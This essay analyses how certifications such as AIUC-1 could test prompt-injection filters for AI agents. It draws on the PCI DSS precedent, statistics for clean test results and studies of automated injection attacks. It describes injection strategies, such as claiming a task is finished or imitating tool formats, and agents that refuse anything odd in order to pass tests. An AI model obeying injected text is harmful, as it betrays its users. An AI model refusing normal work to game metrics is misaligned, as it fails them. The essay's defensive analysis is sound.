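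Certificates can do harm if buyers trust them too much. A company that believes its assistant is safe may connect it to more mailboxes than it otherwise would. AIUC's several roles, which Zeltser criticises, add to this risk. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money on unsafe agents, but Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* describes an arrangement in which another insurer is liable for claims and AIUC keeps a commission. (Mindgard sells AI security services.) The commission may depend partly on losses, which would still give AIUC some incentive to be strict, though less than an insurer that paid the claims itself. A certificate that listed the tools, inputs and attacks covered would reduce false assurance, at least for buyers who read it.

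Finally, vendors have limited security budgets, so spending on a filter may leave less for permissions and tool rules, which protect better against a patient attacker. A certification can avoid this by requiring both, as AIUC-1 does with its controls on tool calls. The problem is more likely if the rule lets vendors choose, as a card industry rule did for almost 17 years, because they will tend to choose the cheapest option.

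### The payment card precedent

Companies that handle card payments follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Its requirement 6.6, which became mandatory on 30 June 2008, gave them two ways to protect public-facing web applications. They could have specialists review the application's code for common flaws, or install a web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach the application. Among older security controls, the firewall is the most similar to an agent's input filter.

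Ristic (2008) made his living from web application firewalls. In *Is PCI 6.6 good for web application firewalls?*, he predicted that the rule would increase sales, but that companies would choose firewalls mainly to avoid a long and expensive code review. He saw a slight danger that they would install the products and then not actively use them, and he wanted the standard to prescribe continuous use. *How to Address PCI DSS Requirement 6.6*, by the firewall seller F5, later described firewalls as a "check-box" purchase under the rule. SC Media's *Good web application security requires multiple approaches* also reported confusion over whether a company with a firewall still had to write secure applications.

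The PCI Security Standards Council tried to correct this in October 2008. It wrote that companies should ideally use both a review and a firewall, and that a proper review could protect at least as well as a firewall if the company fixed the flaws before launch. Installing a firewall alone did not assure compliance, because the company also had to position, configure and monitor it. The company still had to follow a secure development process as well.

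Version 4 of the standard removed the choice. Requirement 6.4.2 makes companies deploy "an automated technical solution to detect and prevent web-based attacks", and since 31 March 2025 auditors have marked the old either/or requirement as not applicable, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How should PCI DSS v4.x requirements noted as superseded by another requirement*. Requirement 6.4.2, in WithPCI's unofficial copy, addresses most of Ristic's old complaint. The product must be running, up to date and producing audit logs, and must either block attacks or raise an alert that someone investigates immediately. The auditor examines the settings and logs and interviews the staff responsible.

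This is a much better way to check that a filter exists than a yearly screenshot. The wording also doesn't tie companies to one kind of product, and the standard's broader objective is real-time protection against malicious attacks. However, the requirement sets no minimum detection rate.

It is unclear whether either version reduced breaches. The council's 2008 guidance gives no figures comparing companies with and without firewalls, and independent studies are hard to find. SQL injection peaked around 2010, two years after the first rule took effect, and David C of the NCSC attributes its later decline to safer defaults in programming tools. That doesn't show that the rule failed, since the number of websites was growing and many handled no card payments, but the evidence is also insufficient to cite PCI DSS as proof that mandatory filtering works.

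The comparison is also limited because companies had an alternative to the firewall. A code review could find an SQL injection flaw, and a programmer could then remove it. No similar fix can remove an agent's tendency to follow instructions, so a filter is more valuable for an agent, though its job is also harder than a firewall's.

### Three ways to word the requirement

A certification body could require that a filter exists (an existence rule), that it covers every input and meets stated error rates (a performance rule), or that the whole agent stays below a stated attack success rate under adaptive testing (an outcome rule).

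| | Evidence an auditor needs | How a vendor could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence rule | Settings, code, logs over the whole period, interviews | Set a threshold that almost nothing exceeds; filter only the chat box |
| Performance rule | A list of every route by which text reaches the model; a test message on each route; results on hostile and harmless text at one threshold | Train the filter on the test's attacks; choose easy harmless text; leave out a route |
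| Outcome rule | Access to the agent as sold; a stated attacker and number of attempts; a definition of success; the share of normal tasks completed | Submit a version with fewer tools; choose a weak attacker; let the agent give up whenever text looks odd |

A rule that only requires a filter to be running, up to date and logging takes little work to check, and two auditors will usually agree on the answer. Its main weakness is that it doesn't set the filter's threshold, so a filter that flags nothing would still pass.

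A performance rule would cover both the threshold and coverage. FINOS recommends filtering wherever data crosses from one zone of trust to another, which for the email assistant includes every fetched message. An auditor could test this by sending a marked but harmless message through the mailbox, the calendar and every other route, then looking for it in the filter's log. The test takes an afternoon and would identify a vendor that filters only what employees type.

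The error rates are harder to test. The auditor has to measure detection and false alarms at the same setting, because a vendor could otherwise report detection at a strict threshold and false alarms at a lenient one. The harmless test text should come from the agent's own tools, since some filters rarely flag plain email but often flag the same kind of message wrapped in field names. The detection rate also depends heavily on which attacks the auditor uses. Choi and colleagues found that Prompt Guard 2 flagged about a third of ordinary injections and none of their forged data. Even if a performance rule is tested fairly, the buyer still won't know what happens when the filter misses an attack.

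An outcome rule measures what the buyer cares about and lets the vendor choose the defence, but "attack success rate" can mean many things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two such rates are comparable only if both are good measures of the same quantity. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, and their examples are jailbreaks, but the argument also applies to prompt injection. They liken a careless comparison to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. A rule therefore has to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, what counts as success, and how to combine repeated attempts. If it doesn't state how to combine attempts, one vendor could report the success rate for a single attempt while another reports the share of tasks on which an attack succeeds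 within 200 attempts.

The definition of success can also change the result. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the scoring in a large public competition. In 32 of its 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's visible answer concealed it. Concealment is worth measuring because a user who sees the theft can react. But if the email assistant sent off the tax documents and mentioned this in its summary, the attack would probably have counted as a failure under those rules, even though most customers would consider it successful. The organisers also write that they had not tuned the concealment judge's passing score on their own data.

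An outcome rule also needs a minimum for useful work, because an agent that stops at anything suspicious has a very low attack success rate. In AgentDyn's tests, PIGuard and ProtectAI nearly disabled the agents they protected, and those agents had very low attack success rates too. He et al. measure the attack success rate and the tasks completed with and without an attack, and a certification could require all three figures.

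### What a clean result proves

Suppose the attacks in a test are independent and each succeeds with probability p. The chance that none of n attempts succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Attempts, none successful | True rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
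| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% |

If 1% or more of injection attempts succeeded, a test of 300 attempts would have less than a 5% chance of recording no successes. Recording none in 5,000 attempts is strong evidence that the filter works, but an attacker who emailed 10,000 similar assistants could still expect up to six successes.

Published pass marks don't always fit this arithmetic. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) proposes a test for agents that handle cryptocurrency, with 100 attempts in each of five categories of attack. To pass, an agent must have an attack success rate below 1% in every category. One success in 100 is already 1%, so the agent has to resist all 500 attempts. Yet resisting all 100 attempts in a category only shows that the rate there is below 3%. The test would also fail an agent with a true rate of 0.1% in every category about 39% of the time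 (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Making more attempts and allowing a few successes would better separate good agents from bad ones.

The proposal also requires filters to detect more than 95% of direct attacks. If a filter catches 97 of 100 test attacks, its true detection rate could still be as low as about 92%. The proposal sets no equivalent threshold for indirect attacks, which matter more to an agent that reads outside data.

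All these figures assume independent attempts. If the tester sends 30 texts ten times each, the 300 attempts contain less information than 300 different texts. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of repeats and ρ measures how closely results for the same text agree, from 0 for not at all to 1 for always. With ten repeats and a ρ of 0.25, the 300 attempts are worth about 92, and a clean result shows only that the rate is below about 3.2%. If ρ is 1, they are worth 30, and the limit is 9.5%. A completely clean test can't reveal ρ, because every text has the same result.

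One measurement suggests that repeats can be nearly independent. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports a test of 174 prompts, each run twice on a very small open-weight model. The results varied 1.24 times as much as independent ones would have. Resending a single prompt ten times succeeded in an estimated 93.6% of cases, compared with over 99% if the attempts had been independent. But that model often obeyed injections, and a resistant agent that fails only on a few unusual texts might behave very differently.

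Adaptive tests make the problem worse, because each attempt builds on the previous ones. He and colleagues ran two automated searches against their hardened agents, with up to about 250 attempts at each of 40 tasks. One search never succeeded against the hardened Llama-8B. It may have failed as many as 10,000 times, but those attempts amount to only 40 results, one per task. Even if the tasks were a random sample, 40 results would only put the share of vulnerable tasks below about 7%. When the attacker adapts, an auditor should therefore count tasks and report the number of attempts separately.

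A test result applies only to attacks like those tested, however large the sample. In He and colleagues' static tests, two kinds of attack never succeeded in 840 attempts against Qwen3-4B with Prompt Guard. An auditor who tested only those two kinds would have put the attack success rate below 0.4%. But a third kind, which imitates the format of the agent's tools, succeeded 31% of the time against the same agent and filter.

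### Thousands of attacks, a few tricks

Companies usually advertise how many attacks a test includes, not how varied they are. Sensiba, for instance, says an agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before it can get an AIUC-1 certificate. A study by He et al. examined whether a large collection of successful attacks is as valuable as it sounds.

The researchers used two published programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, each of which trains a language model by trial and error to write injections. On 560 practice tasks with Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33% of the tasks and collected 4,282 working attacks, while PISmith succeeded on 69% and collected 7,132. On Llama-8B the collections were similar in size, at 1,671 and 1,783. The researchers then trained copies of each model to resist one of the two collections, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of correct behaviour.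 They tested each copy against three unfamiliar attacks on 40 new tasks and recorded its worst result.

| Model and training | Tasks hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Tasks hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
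| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. The experiment is good evidence that 2,850 extra attacks need not make an agent safer, but weak evidence that they make it less safe. Three of the differences are only one or two tasks. On Llama-8B, the larger collection was only 7% larger than the other, and on Qwen3-4B the two training methods gave opposite results. Zorz adds that the researchers picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected model on them.

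He and his colleagues suspect that the programs kept reusing a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but those features reward differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could satisfy its variety reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To check for repetition, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They grouped the descriptions into a short list of basic strategies, then scored how well the strategies found so far explained a separate set of attacks, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The score should have kept rising if a program kept finding new strategies. RL-Hammer's levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B, and PISmith's stalled or fell after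 the early rounds. The researchers' own program, which earns a reward for strategies not yet on the list, reached about 0.60 and 0.77.

Their program also collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and training on them gave the best defence in all four comparisons. So a large collection can be useful if it is varied. But the score has weaknesses. A language model both describes the attacks and grades the explanations, and the separate attacks all came from one source. The researchers also acknowledge that the collections differed in size and sampling method.

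An auditor can still apply the lesson with little extra work by sorting the attacks by strategy and reporting each group separately. If no attack succeeds, 300 attempts at each of ten strategies are more informative than 3,000 attempts of which 2,900 use the same trick. AIUC-1 already requires vendors to have a taxonomy of adversarial risks, which could be a starting point for the groups.

### Who chooses the attacks

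A vendor that chooses its own test attacks can pick ones it knows will fail. A public list of attacks lets everyone see what the test covers, but vendors will train their filters on it, sometimes without meaning to. If a certification body keeps one secret list, every certified agent may be vulnerable to the same attacks that the list omits.

According to Schellman, which audits against the AIUC-1 standard, AIUC first helps the vendor close gaps in its policies and technical measures, then runs the technical tests. This help probably makes agents safer, but people who have just advised a vendor on its defences know which attacks those defences handle, and may test with similar ones without meaning to favour the vendor. Schellman describes itself as an independent assessor only, but it evaluates the evidence rather than running the tests.

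A workable compromise would be to publish the strategies and the number of attempts at each, keep the exact texts secret, and have a second organisation add more attacks. Public competitions are a good source of attacks, because hundreds of people think of more approaches than one program does. Part of the test should be adaptive, and the report should state the attacker and the number of attempts for that part. The tester should also change some of the texts every time, or repeat audits will increasingly measure whether the vendor's filter recognises attacks from earlier audits.

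### Retesting after a change

A test result applies to the agent as it was when tested. AIUC advises banks to reassess an agent after changes to its model, tools, safety settings, guardrails or memory, or when the threat changes. It generally prefers retesting only the affected parts, if the bank can show that the rest is unaffected.

That condition is easy to meet for some changes. If the email vendor adjusts only the filter's threshold, it can rerun stored hostile and harmless messages through the filter within minutes. If it replaces the model, the old attack success rate no longer applies, and the adaptive test has to start again. A new file-sharing tool might require no change to the filter but would give an attacker another way to get documents out. Kholkar and Ahuja suggest automating part of this work by regenerating their filters whenever the design documents or code change significantly,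 keeping each version, and blocking any new version that does worse on earlier tests.

Vendors that rent a model or a filter may not know when it changes. A certification could require them to record the version in use and to get notice of changes from the supplier. Quarterly tests, as under AIUC-1, limit how long a change can go unnoticed, but an agent could still be attacked in the three months between tests.

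Retesting also gives vendors a way to cheat. An agent with a true attack success rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 attempts without a successful attack. If the vendor can repeat the test ten times and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 40%. The auditor therefore needs the results of every run, including any that the vendor describes as practice.

### Private mail in the logs

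The best evidence that a filter worked all year is its log, but an email filter's log contains other people's email. When attacks are rare, most flags are false alarms, so a log of flagged messages would be mostly private mail from people who did nothing wrong. It would also omit the attacks that the filter missed. To find those, the vendor would have to store nearly all messages, including the ones the filter passed.

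AIUC-1 has requirements on both logging and privacy, and the two can conflict. B005 encourages vendors to log flagged prompts within the limits of privacy law. The typical evidence listed in the copy at myctrl.tools includes how long the vendor keeps these logs and which details it leaves out. Another requirement makes vendors prevent personal data from leaking through logs, for example by redacting it before storage. AIUC's filing recommends that banks keep records of inputs, retrieved content and tool calls so that someone can reconstruct an incident. Redaction protects the sender's privacy, but it may remove the address or account number that would show what an attacker wanted.

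For most audit purposes, the vendor can record each message's time, route and score, the filter's version and the action taken, without keeping the text. This record is enough to show that the filter was running and covered the mailbox. The vendor could keep the full text of high-scoring messages for a few weeks and give access only to the people who investigate them. To measure detection and false alarms, the auditor can send invented emails through a test account, so that nobody outside the company has to read an employee's mail.
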